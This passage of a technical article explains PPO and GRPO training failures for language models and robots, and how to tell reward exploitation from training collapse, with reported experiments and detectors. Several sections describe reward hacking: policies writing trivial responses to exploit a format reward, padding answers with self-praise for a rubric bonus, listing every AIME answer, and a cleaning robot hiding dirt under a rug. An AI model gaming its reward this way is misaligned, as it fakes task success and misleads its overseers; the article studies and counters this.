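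Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use a value model trained with a different $\lambda$ from its own without additional bias. But their derivation removes only the value prediction at the token's own state, so at $\lambda = 0.95$ errors in the predictions at later states can still bias the policy's updates.

### Predictions that hardly change within an answer

Two papers from September 2026 found problems that remained even when researchers trained the value model before the policy and used $\lambda = 1$ for its targets. In one, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the value model can detect when an answer goes wrong. They interrupted each of 64 answers at 19 points and had the policy finish it 128 to 256 times from each point. The share of correct endings is a good estimate of the true value at that point.

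The true value often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the value model's prediction barely changed and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*. As PPO training went on, the value model got better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of success until a mistake halfway through cuts it to 10%, and the final answer is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction. With accurate predictions, the tokens up to and including the mistake get −0.7, and those after it get −0.1. With a flat prediction of 0.4, every token gets −0.4, so PPO discourages the tokens after the mistake as strongly as the mistake itself.

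#### Why predictions flatten

Part of the explanation is in the loss. At $\lambda = 1$, all tokens in an answer have the same target, the final reward $R$. If $m$ is the average prediction over the answer, the average squared loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(V(s_t) - R)^2\big] = (m - R)^2 + \operatorname{mean}_t\big[(V(s_t) - m)^2\big]$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer. Suppose the predictions at three points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the answer is right. The average loss is 0.31, of which 0.25 comes from the average prediction being too low and 0.06 from the variance. Predicting 0.5 at all three points would give a loss of 0.25, even if the rising predictions were the true values.

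Over enough answers, the squared loss is lowest when every prediction equals the true value, not when predictions are flat, because answers that pass through good states succeed more often. But a long answer contains thousands of states that may never occur again, and its single outcome does not show which of them were good.

Li and colleagues also point to the similarity of neighbouring states, which differ by one token. They found that updates from nearby tokens change the value model in nearly the same direction, and that updates from tokens further apart are less similar. When thousands of tokens have the same target, many of their updates are therefore nearly identical, which can make the model's predictions more alike.

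The researchers tested whether the problem exists outside language models using FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes. The moves are partly random, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The true value of each cell is therefore the chance of reaching the goal from there, which the researchers could compare with the value model's prediction. As they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. Larger grids probably also left less data per cell, so insufficient training may explain some of this.

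#### Training on three tokens per answer

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, changes only which tokens the value loss applies to. The value model still makes a prediction at every token, but it trains only on the predictions 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the answer. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth training point at 95%.

The researchers measured how well the predictions followed the rises and falls in true value within an answer. SP³O's squared error was 36% lower than PPO's 30% of the way through the answer, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. SP³O trains on these same points, so the figures don't show how much it helps between them.

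SP³O also improved the policies. On average across seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.6 with SP³O and 37.6 with PPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.5 with SP³O and 48.5 with PPO.

In further tests on the smaller model, training on three, four or eight points worked well, while 16 or 64 gave results close to those of ordinary PPO. The loss formula alone can't explain the gain, because three randomly placed points also restrict the variance term to three predictions, yet they scored 36.6, slightly below PPO. The spacing and position of the points must therefore matter. Without the extra point near the end, the score was 44.1, and the share of answers with repetitive text rose from 1% to 18%.

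### What happens to answers that run out of space?

Developers often exclude *truncated* answers, those that hit the length limit, from policy updates because an unfinished answer might have turned out to be correct, which makes its reward unreliable. The other September paper, *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026), shows what goes wrong if developers also exclude these answers from the value model's training.

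Take two policies for the same problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or truncated one.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that finish | 90% | 30% |
| Correct among finished answers | 50% | 80% |
| Correct among all answers | 45% | 24% |

Policy A solves the problem almost twice as often as policy B, but B looks better if you count only finished answers. Dropping truncated answers from both the policy and value model updates introduces the same error into PPO.

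To see why, let $C$ mean that an answer finishes. The average reward of finished answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, C] = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in C} \pi(\tau \mid s)\, R(\tau)}{P(C \mid s)}$$

where $\tau$ is a complete answer to prompt $s$. The policy can raise this fraction by writing better finished answers or by failing to finish those that would have been wrong. The gradient of the fraction works out as

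$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, C] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, C])\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau \mid s) \,\big|\, s, C\big]$$

A value model trained only on finished answers learns to predict the quantity that this formula subtracts from $R$. The policy update is then the gradient of the success rate among finished answers, so it does not encourage the policy to finish.

If the value model trains on all answers, including truncated ones, it predicts less than the average reward for finished answers. For policy B, it predicts 0.24, while finished answers receive an average reward of 0.8, so their average advantage is +0.56. For policy A, that advantage is only +0.05. The policy update therefore favors finishing most strongly when truncation is most common, even though it excludes truncated answers. This derivation treats a whole answer as one action and ignores clipping, and Zhou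 and colleagues note that it may not hold exactly when PPO computes an advantage for each token.

They tested this on programming problems with graded scores, using Qwen3.5, a model with 9 billion parameters, and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Truncated answers left out of | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither network's updates | Reward collapsed repeatedly |
| Both networks' updates | Finished answers improved, but nearly all answers came to hit the limit |
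| Policy updates only | Highest reward, but with a sharp drop near step 160 |

In the case shown in the middle row, a designer who monitored only finished answers would have seen steady progress. The researchers hadn't changed the reward formula, but their rule for discarding data changed the goal, much as the rules for ending episodes changed it for walking robots.

### When noisy prompts dominate the updates

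Keeping truncated answers in the value model's training makes its targets noisier, and the noise differs from prompt to prompt. For any prompt, the expected squared loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V - R)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(V - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(R \mid s)$$

Training can reduce the part of the value model's loss that comes from errors in its predicted average reward, but not the part that comes from the variance of the rewards around that average. As its predictions improve, the variance makes up more of the loss. Suppose the model already predicts the correct average for two prompts, with rewards that vary by about 0.02 on one and 0.3 on the other. It needs no correction on either, but samples from the noisier prompt typically produce gradients 15 times as large if the network's internal features are of similar size. Over many batches these gradients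 would cancel, but in a single batch they can outweigh the updates for prompts on which the value model is still wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in 512 answers from each of three points in training, and it grew stronger as training went on. Their method, EasyPPO, combines three changes:

- It leaves truncated answers out of policy updates but keeps them for the value model.
- It divides each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Positive weights like these don't change the ideal prediction for any prompt, only how strongly each one affects a batch. A minimum divisor stops prompts with identical rewards from getting enormous weights.
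- It splits each batch into four chunks for the value model's updates. Gradient clipping then applies to each chunk separately, so one extreme answer weakens the contribution of only the other answers in its own chunk.

Using smaller chunks has a downside because they average out less noise. In a test without the noise weighting, performance dropped but then recovered when the value model used the whole batch at once. When the researchers split the batch into four, performance collapsed and did not recover. With the weighting, both versions were stable.

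The main comparison covered FrontierCS (programming with graded scores), the 2024 AIME, and Search-R1, where the model answers questions using a search engine. The scores are each method's best during training.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, truncated answers left out of policy updates | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
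| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

HL-Gauss PPO predicts a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number. VAPO, a later method from Yuan's group, builds on value pretraining and decoupled GAE. Its poor results suggest that those two fixes are not enough on every task, although Zhou and colleagues tested it without one component, an additional training loss on correct answers.

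EasyPPO's relative gains over PPO are 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%, or 1.9, 1.5 and 3.7 points. Each method was run only once per task, so chance could explain the smallest gain. The comparison also doesn't measure the harm of leaving truncated answers out of both networks' updates, because the PPO baseline included them all.

The difference in stability is more convincing. Every method except EasyPPO collapsed on at least one task, which a table of best scores does not show. Zhou and colleagues ran EasyPPO and the version in the second row three times each on FrontierCS. Two runs of the second-row version collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did.

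### Does removing the value model help?

All these faults would disappear if PPO had no value model. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, removes it and keeps PPO's clipping. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

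Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token in a correct answer gets +1.73 and each token in a wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO doesn't use a value model, so it avoids pretraining one and relying on predictions that become outdated as the policy changes. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Bringing Value Models Back* that a GRPO iteration takes about 0.6 times the computation of a PPO iteration. GRPO's baseline is the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt, so it also measures how well the current policy does on that prompt.

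GRPO does not distinguish between the tokens in an answer. If an answer contains nine correct steps and then a mistake, GRPO discourages all ten steps equally. Over many answers, the correct steps should also appear in successful attempts and regain their probability, but this takes more samples. A flat value model has much the same effect, so a PPO run with severe value flattening uses extra compute and memory on a value model for little benefit.

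#### GRPO can collapse too

Training can still fail without a value model. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied small Qwen2.5 models that learned to answer questions with a search engine. They tracked how likely the policy was to produce its correct answers. GRPO should raise this probability, but early in training it stayed flat while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, it declined steadily while the reward kept rising. The probability then fell sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

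They connect this directly to the equal treatment of tokens. The first thing the policy writes is usually a search query, and a good query can still lead to a wrong answer. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search. GRPO makes the query less likely each time the final answer is wrong, and because the queries are so similar, this also makes the correct answers less likely. Once the policy has become less confident, its unlikely wrong answers produce larger gradients, which speed up the decline.

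Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when an update makes an answer's actions less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. With this penalty, training stayed stable. The average score over seven question-answering benchmarks was 45% higher than with plain GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model. Part of that gain presumably comes from training not collapsing.

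Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, found that training can also collapse with methods that have no value model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with images, without the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy. GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ all collapsed midway through training.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to PPO's clipping rule, which by design leaves the correction unclipped when a bad action has become more likely. The correction grows with the probability ratio, so if the ratio of a token in a wrong answer jumps to 10, the gradient is ten times as large as at a ratio of 1. A few such tokens can dominate an update. Limiting the ratio to 3 for negative advantages prevented the collapse, and so did penalizing the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. GRPO inherits PPO's clipping rule, so it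 has the same weakness even though it has no value model.

#### Is PPO steadier?

Deng and colleagues note that in several earlier systems for training models to use tools, GRPO collapsed while PPO stayed comparatively stable. That would make sense if value predictions reduce the penalty a good search query receives for a later mistake.

But later results on a similar task don't support a general rule that PPO is steadier. In the Search-R1 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, ordinary PPO's scores improved at first and then fell to nearly zero on all seven test sets. These experiments used a newer, larger model and different settings, so both findings can be correct. Whether PPO is steadier seems to depend on how well its value model works in a particular set-up.

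### Value models that reason before they predict

Shan and colleagues argue that developers gave up on value models too early. An ordinary value model reads the unfinished answer and immediately outputs a number, but judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed may require working through the proof. They cite complexity-theory results showing that, under a widely held assumption, a network of fixed depth whose width grows only polynomially with the size of the problem cannot compute some value functions in one pass. These are worst-case results, and they don't establish that ordinary mathematics problems are among the hard cases.

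In a more direct experiment, they froze a policy with 8 billion parameters and trained value models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger models were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied a lot between seeds.

They then built a *generative* value model, which writes brief reasoning about the unfinished answer and ends with a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average success rate, because a problem's difficulty can depend on the policy. The value model's training reward is $1 - (r - \hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the policy's actual reward and $\hat v$ is the score divided by 10.

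The generative value models were more accurate than ordinary ones at every size, and they improved as they grew. They also ranked possible next steps better. Given eight candidates, the generative model picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary model and 12.5% for a random guess. Both models were still imprecise. On problems like those in training, the typical error in the predicted chance of success was about 23 percentage points for the generative model and 26 for the ordinary one.

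The effect on the policy was modest. In a single run, the policy averaged 51.9 over six mathematics benchmarks, while three VC-PPO runs averaged 50.9 and three GRPO runs 50.0. The best VC-PPO run reached 51.2. Each iteration took about 2.1 times the computation of PPO and nearly four times that of GRPO. Shan and colleagues didn't tune the method to reduce computation, but they calculate that making fewer predictions per answer, or training the value model on only some of its predictions, would do so.

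SP³O improved an ordinary value model just by training it on fewer tokens, which is a reason to doubt that one-pass prediction is the main obstacle. No experiment here compares the two approaches directly. The table lists the comparisons with GRPO. The scores come from different benchmarks, so only those in the same row are comparable.

| Source and model size | GRPO | Ordinary PPO | Improved value model |
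|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 32 billion, 8k tokens | 35.8 | 5.6 | 41.9 (VC-PPO) |
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 (SP³O) |
| Li and colleagues, 8 billion | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 (SP³O) |
| Shan and colleagues, 8 billion | 50.0 | not tested | 50.9 (VC-PPO), 51.9 (generative) |

PPO beats GRPO in every row when the value model gets special treatment, and otherwise ranges from far worse than GRPO to slightly better. But each row comes from researchers who were proposing a new value model and had more reason to tune it than GRPO.

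### A faulty reward stays faulty

Both PPO and GRPO calculate advantages from the reward, so neither can detect a faulty checker. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose a checker accepts any response that contains the right number, and one of eight responses lists all thousand numbers. If the other seven attempt to solve the problem and fail, GRPO gives the list an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt −0.38. PPO with a perfectly accurate value model would also favour the list, since the value model would correctly predict a low reward for the failed attempts.

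Liu and colleagues observed reward hacking in experiments that rewarded both correct format and correct answers. Two of the methods they tested had no value model and no clipping. Their training curves looked stable, but the policies ended up writing trivial responses, such as only the marker that opens the reasoning, which exploited the format reward without solving anything. The format reward was also open to exploitation in the versions with clipping, but those did not end up this way, so the researchers suspect that overly large updates made the exploit easier to reach.

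Responses also became very short in Yuan's PPO runs, but there the checker did not reward brevity and the value model was the cause. A graph of response length would look much the same for both failures, even though Yuan's requires a better value model rather than a better reward.

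## How can exploitation be told apart from a training failure?

The basic test is to freeze the policy, run it in fresh episodes, and record both its total reward under the written formula and a separate measure of the intended goal, such as distance walked or races finished. A high reward with a poor result on the goal measure suggests exploitation, while a drop in both suggests a training failure.

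The first score should be the raw reward, before any scaling or clipping, and should contain no value predictions, since those may be the problem. The goal measure should not share sensors or code with the reward. In Osei's cleaning grid, a second reading from the dirt sensor would also have missed the dirt under the rug. A handful of episodes is rarely enough. If the real success rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 9 percentage points with 30 episodes and 2.5 with 400.

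### What counts as a high reward?

The designer can compare the trained policy's score under the written reward with the score of a policy that does the task. This competent policy can be an earlier copy if performance has dropped, or a hand-written controller or human player if the trained policy has never done the task. If the competent policy scores lower, the reward ranks the failure above at least this way of succeeding. If it scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and training failed to find the better one.

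The walking robot with a survival bonus of 2 could stand still for either reason. If every possible walker falls about once in 100 steps, standing still earns more than walking, and the robot is following its reward. If a walker that rarely falls is possible, PPO has got stuck on a policy that earns less. The robot's behaviour and training curves could be identical in both cases.

walkinglabs' *Appendix A*, a debugging guide for students, recommends a similar check before training starts. It compares 100 episodes from a random policy with 100 from a weak hand-written expert. If the expert doesn't clearly score better, the designer should debug the environment and the reward first.

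### Two earlier cases and some mixed ones

The Bulbasaur agents in Pokémon Red kept collecting healing rewards but never reached Cerulean City, which suggests they were exploiting the reward. Yuan's first PPO run looks more like a training failure, because the checker's scores fell as the answers got shorter.

Other runs are harder to classify because one reward term improves while a weaker one has little effect on training. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 100 per crash and crashes on 1% of its steps, so the crash term averages −1 per step, while the speed term averages 0.5. Training cuts crashes to 0.1% of steps, which raises the total from −0.5 to 0.4, but the robot is no faster. This looks like exploitation to a designer who measures only speed, but a faster robot with the same crash rate would score higher still. The reward formula may therefore be sound, and the speed signal too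 weak for PPO to learn from. The formula is at fault only if going faster causes enough crashes to lower the total reward, which happens when a 0.1 increase in the speed term raises the crash rate by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The written reward can cause a failure even if it doesn't rise. In Pan's experiment with finer actions, it stayed about level while the true reward fell. A policy can also exploit the reward first and collapse later, so the designer should test several saved copies of the policy in the order they were saved, not just the last.

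### What the routine measurements show

**Reward terms.** Logging each term separately shows where the reward comes from, but not whether anyone wants the behaviour that earns it. The log should include both the average and the standard deviation of each term. In the crash example, the crash term ends up averaging only −0.1 per step, but its standard deviation is about 3.2, so crashes still dominate the advantages.

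**Episode length.** Without discounting, the return is the average reward per step times the number of steps, so it can rise just because episodes get longer. If the return rises while episodes get shorter, the policy may be ending them early to escape penalties. The share of truncated episodes also matters, as the experiments with truncated answers showed. Neither measurement is enough to determine why the length changed.

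**Explained variance.** This measures how much of the variation in returns the value model predicts:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant prediction and negative for something worse than a constant. It can mislead in several ways:

- It ignores constant errors. A value model that overrates every state by 10 can still score 1, although such an error acts like a survival bonus.
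- Many programs replace $G$ with the training target, which is the old prediction plus the advantage. If predictions have a standard deviation of 5 and advantages an unrelated one of 1, the result is $1 - 1/26 \approx 0.96$, whatever the true values are. Ilyas and colleagues found just this kind of gap between targets and true values. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, also report that value networks struggle to fit actual returns.
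- A high score can come from the easy part of the job. Suppose a language model solves half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A value model that knows only which prompt is which scores 0.64, though it can't tell a good step from a mistake.
- A low score may be nobody's fault. If success depends on luck alone, even a perfect value model scores 0.

A better check on a value prediction is to run the policy many times from the same state and average the returns. Li and colleagues did this with half-finished answers, and it also works in a simulator that can return to a saved state. The standard error of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns and $n$ is the number of runs, so 128 runs with even odds of success leave an error of about 4 percentage points. The average estimates the true value under the written reward,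 which may still be the wrong reward. The method also takes many runs, and a real robot can't restart from an arbitrary state.

PPO programs usually estimate the KL divergence between the old and new policies as $-\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t[\log \rho_t]$. Because this is an average, it can miss a large change in a few states. A divergence of 1 in 1% of states and 0 elsewhere gives only 0.01. The clipped share is the fraction of samples with $|\rho_t - 1| > \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, it counts a ratio of 1.21 the same as a ratio of 10. Both measure the size of an update but not its direction. As rules of thumb, walkinglabs suggests stopping an update when the divergence passes twice its target, and lowering the learning rate or the number of epochs when the clipped share passes 0.4.

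A policy's randomness in a given state can be measured by its entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, if it chooses from a list of actions, or by $\sigma$ if it samples from a normal distribution. Low entropy can mean that the policy has mastered the task or that it settled too early. High entropy can mean healthy exploration or a policy that no longer responds to its input. Comparing the action probabilities in very different states helps distinguish these last two cases.

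The table assumes that the designer has both scores from the basic test.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward high, goal measure poor, one term supplies most of the reward | Exploited reward | Watch the highest-scoring episodes; score a competent policy under the formula |
| Total reward rises, one term stays flat | That term is drowned out, or conflicts with another | Compare the terms' standard deviations; score a policy that does better on the flat term |
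| Return rises as episodes lengthen, reward per step doesn't | The policy collects a bonus by delaying the end | Compare the reward for finishing with the reward for continuing |
| Return rises as episodes shorten, goal measure poor | Ending early avoids penalties | Score a policy that ends the episode at once |
| Finished episodes improve, more are truncated | The rule for discarding data favours not finishing | Score all episodes together |
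| Both scores fall after a jump in KL divergence or clipped share | Updates too large | Restart from the last good copy with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs |
| Both scores fall, rollouts contradict the value model | Misleading advantages | Freeze the policy and refit the value model, then test it on new episodes |
| Both scores fall, action probabilities hardly vary between states | Damaged policy network | Measure feature rank and dead neurons |
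| Both scores low from the start, nearly all returns equal | Reward too sparse | Compare returns from a random policy and a weak expert |
| Goal measure good, written reward low | The formula penalises good behaviour, or the goal measure is faulty | Watch the episodes and check the signs of the terms |

For the refitting check, walkinglabs recommends training the value model alone on one fixed batch. If the model can't fit that batch, its inputs, targets or settings need attention. Fitting it is weaker evidence that the model works, because a large network can memorise a batch, so the check in the table also uses new episodes.

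### Warning signs when nobody can measure the goal

When the goal is too expensive to measure often, other measurements can hint at exploitation. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on a reward learned from human preferences. The reward rose and the training loss settled, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the answers better. Three other measurements changed markedly: the KL divergence from the starting model, the length of the answers, which grew, and their perplexity, which fell. (Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the words it writes.) Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse", but it would count as exploitation under the basic test because the reward stayed high. These changes justify only a closer look, because a model that is learning a better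 style may also write longer and more confident answers.

#### Polynomaly

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem, Polynomaly. A detector receives a *trusted policy*, which people have verified as acceptable though not the best possible. It must then decide, without access to the true reward, whether an unknown policy is acceptable or problematic. The benchmark has 74 policies, trained with PPO on their traffic and pandemic tasks. The trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks, which had shown no reward hacking.

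The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities $P$ with the probabilities $Q$ that the trusted policy would give in the same state. One measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

and another is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The detector then takes the average distance over the episode or the range between the smallest and the largest. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random problematic policy gets a higher score than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

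| Task and fault | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured too narrowly | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed for commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
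| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60% on at least one task. The two detectors that use averages do little better than guessing on the blocked merge, the clearest exploit in the set. The detector that uses the range does better there, perhaps because the policies differ sharply at only a few moments and averaging would dilute those differences.

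Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). All three detectors reach 0.82 on the first task, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies, with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1. The scores are also optimistic because they use whichever threshold turned out best.

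One author labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, so real cases would be harder. A bigger limitation is that the detectors measure difference from the trusted policy, and a much better policy or a collapsed one would also differ. Telling exploitation from a training failure therefore requires checking the written reward as well as the alarm.

#### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

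*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors and tests them on games, simulated robots and small custom tasks, with PPO among five algorithms. One detector raises an alarm when the correlation between the written reward and the true objective falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. It would miss many of Pan's failures, in which that correlation stayed high. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the combined detectors had 78% precision and 82% recall.

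Those figures depend on how common hacking is. Experts found it in 21% of the episodes, which implies that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean ones. If only 2% of episodes involved hacking, about four in five alarms would be false at the same error rates. The paper also gives two different values for the combined detector's AUROC, 0.808 and 0.863. The method needs a well-defined true objective, and a designer who has one can already run the basic test.

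More recent work concentrates on language models. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known fault in the reward to date the start of hacking. A language model scored each answer, and the reward added a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature such as self-praise. They dated hacking from the step at which two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and hacking appeared in six of eight settings.

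Their detector is a language-model agent that searches the training log for changes between early and late answers. It receives the prompts, answers, scoring criteria and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version missed the reference dates by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, including 82 in a single run. General coding agents missed by 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation found no hacking in three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison measures how accurately the detectors date it, but not how often they raise false alarms.

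*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a method for predicting, before training starts, when reward hacking will begin. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit a loophole. The simulator learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups. Its typical error for the median onset was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably bring an earlier onset. The method needs a detector for the exploit from the beginning, so it can't predict the onset for a loophole that nobody has found.

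A much simpler rule, from *EvalStop* (2026), stops a run after a set number of consecutive falls in an evaluation score. It had 98% precision and 99% recall, but this was in a simulator where every run was either healthy or hacking. In real training, a collapse also lowers the evaluation score, so the rule would rightly stop both hacking and collapsed runs. The designer would still have to check the written reward to tell them apart.

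## What reduces exploitation of a hand-written reward?

A reward formula doesn't contain the information needed to correct it, so every remedy relies on something else the designer knows, such as what the exploit looks like or how an acceptable policy behaves. A remedy fails where that knowledge is missing or wrong.

| Remedy | What the designer must already have |
|---|---|
| Penalty for a known exploit | A way to detect the exploit |
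| Stopping early | A separate measure of the goal |
| Constraint | A harm the software can measure, and a limit for it |
| Staying near a trusted policy | A policy that behaves acceptably |
| Repair from preferences | People who can tell a better episode from a worse one |
| Training against the worst plausible reward | A trusted policy, and an estimate of how well the reward tracks the goal |
| Discounting uncertain rewards | Estimates of doubt that are high where the reward is wrong |
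| Screening experiences | Early data that contain no exploits |

### Patching, simplifying and stopping early

Designers usually fix a hand-written reward by trial and error. They train a policy, watch what it does, edit the formula to remove the unwanted incentive and train again. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) suspect that this process can eventually produce a usable reward, but that it is slow and requires reinforcement learning expertise that many domain experts lack.

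A patch has to make the exploit earn less than the task. If each use of the exploit earns 3 points more than doing the task as intended for the same time, a penalty slightly above 3 is enough, provided the software detects every use. If it detects one use in five, the penalty has to exceed 15. If the detector also wrongly flags 5% of legitimate attempts, that penalty lowers the average reward for all legitimate attempts by about 0.75 points. The policy can also earn more by finding a variant of the exploit that the detector misses. In hide-and-seek, even the strictest edge penalty only delayed the trick of trapping the seekers.

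Removing a term can work better than adding one, because a policy might pursue any extra reward for its own sake. In Booth's food-and-water grid, the goal score alone was the best reward for PPO, but a humanoid starting from random weights couldn't learn from a goal score alone. A term may also be useful, as the healing reward in Pokémon Red was for the Squirtle agents.

Early stopping can reduce exploitation without changing the reward. The designer periodically measures how well the policy achieves the intended goal and keeps the saved copy that does best. This would have worked for most of the code-repair controllers, which did well early in training and failed later. It doesn't help if training never produces a good policy before the exploit, and it gives up any real progress that would have come later.

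### Limits in place of weights

A designer may find it easier to name an acceptable number of collisions than to decide how many points a collision should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning takes the limit as its input and works out the price during training. It maximises the proxy return $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$ while keeping an expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ at or below a limit $d$. The standard method subtracts the excess cost from the objective, multiplied by a number $\nu$ that changes as training goes on:

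$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \nu\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose the limit is 2 collisions per episode, the robot averages 7, and $\eta$ is 0.05. The multiplier then rises by 0.25 after every batch while the average stays at 7. If the average drops to 1, the multiplier falls by 0.05 per batch. It settles at the value where the robot just meets the limit, or at zero if the robot would meet the limit without the penalty.

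The multiplier can overshoot. In the example, it takes five batches at 1 collision to undo one batch at 7, so the multiplier may be very high by the time a slow learner improves. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising and the penalty overwhelms the task reward. A changing multiplier also changes the reward that a single value model has to predict, so implementations often train a second value model for the constrained quantity alone and combine the two advantages. The limit also applies only to the average, so nine episodes with no collisions and one with 20 satisfy a limit of 2.

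Constraints can fix badly weighted reward terms, but they can't address a concern that nobody listed. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained training moves the difficulty from designing the reward to specifying the constraints. An experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) is consistent with that objection. Agents crossed a ten-by-ten grid in which three trap cells gave a deceptive reward. An agent trained with constrained policy optimization, a method that enforces cost limits, visited the traps about 4,300 times in the last 100 episodes, as often as an ordinary deep Q-network did. Presumably its cost didn't count trap visits.

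#### The cleaning robot, with a cost for hiding dirt

Osei applied a constraint to the cleaning robot that hid dirt under a rug. The new cost was 1 for each piece of dirt the robot hid, plus 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The multiplier stayed at 2, so in practice this was a weighted penalty rather than the adaptive scheme above.

| | Without the cost | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
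| Final sensor reading (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Times the robot hid dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The sensor reading is the same in both columns, so a designer watching only the reward would have seen no improvement.

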